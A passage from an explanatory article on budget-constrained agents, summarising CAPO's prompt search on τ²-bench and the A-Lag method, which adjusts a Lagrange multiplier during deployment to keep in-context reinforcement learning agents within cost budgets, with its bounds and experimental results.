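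CAPO was tested on τ²-bench, a set of tasks for customer-service agents, using three domains and two task models. In each of the six combinations, at least one version of CAPO found a prompt that met every budget. Methods that used fixed weights, or looked for good trade-offs without budgets, found such a prompt in at most one combination.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far the search can be from the best trade-off, but it represents text as points in a continuous space and assumes that rewrites tend to move in a useful direction. Dong and colleagues claim only that the actual prompt kept average costs within budget on the evaluation tasks. Developers could get a confidence bound by testing the chosen prompt on new tasks, as with any finished system. However, Dong and colleagues stress that a prompt can't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

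### Updating the multiplier during deployment

A prompt or a trained network stays the same when the task changes. In safe in-context reinforcement learning, a network with fixed weights adapts to a new task by using the record of its own attempts, and it must keep its expected cost within budget on every attempt. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier that keeps changing after training.

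Their method, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action and multiplies the network's probability for that action by exp(−λĉ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The multiplier λ starts at zero. After each episode it changes by

η · (episode cost − budget) / B_max,

where B_max is the largest budget used in training, and it must stay between 0 and a cap. Suppose the delivery robot chooses either route half the time, and the predicted costs are 1 for the corridor and 0 for the long way. With λ = 1 it takes the corridor 27% of the time, and with λ = 2, 12%.

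Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost if the record of past attempts stays the same. They state that this does not guarantee staying within the budget, because different actions lead to a different record and the prediction covers only the next step. For example, speeding towards the staircase has no immediate cost.

The update rule also bounds actual costs if the cap never cuts off an increase in λ. Because A-Lag sets η equal to the cap, the same sum as in Lagrangian training then shows that the total cost over all episodes exceeds the total budget by at most B_max. Over ten episodes, the average excess is at most a tenth of B_max. But the cap takes effect when costs stay high despite the penalty, so the bound may not hold when a guarantee would matter most.

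The experiments used a grid maze, two navigation tasks and two simulated running robots, with goals or speed limits that did not appear in training. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD, the same approach without a multiplier, in all five environments, but it also had a lower final reward in four of them. Costs usually exceeded the budget by the most in the first episode, before λ had risen.

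Average cost doesn't show how often or by how much individual episodes exceed the budget. On the Ant, A-Lag exceeded it in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%, but A-Lag's violations were about twice as large, so the average excess was the same. Most of the difference in frequency didn't come from the multiplier. With λ held at zero, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 21% of episodes, and its average excess was smaller, 1.56 instead of 2.23. The cost predictor doesn't affect how the rest of the network trains, so the gap between 36% and 21% is probably due to chance differences between training runs.

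A-Lag relaxes the assumption that the agent trains on the task it will face. It still requires an observed cost, a task that stays the same during deployment, and a fresh start after each episode. The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so A-Lag doesn't help prevent the first collision, though it can make a second less likely.
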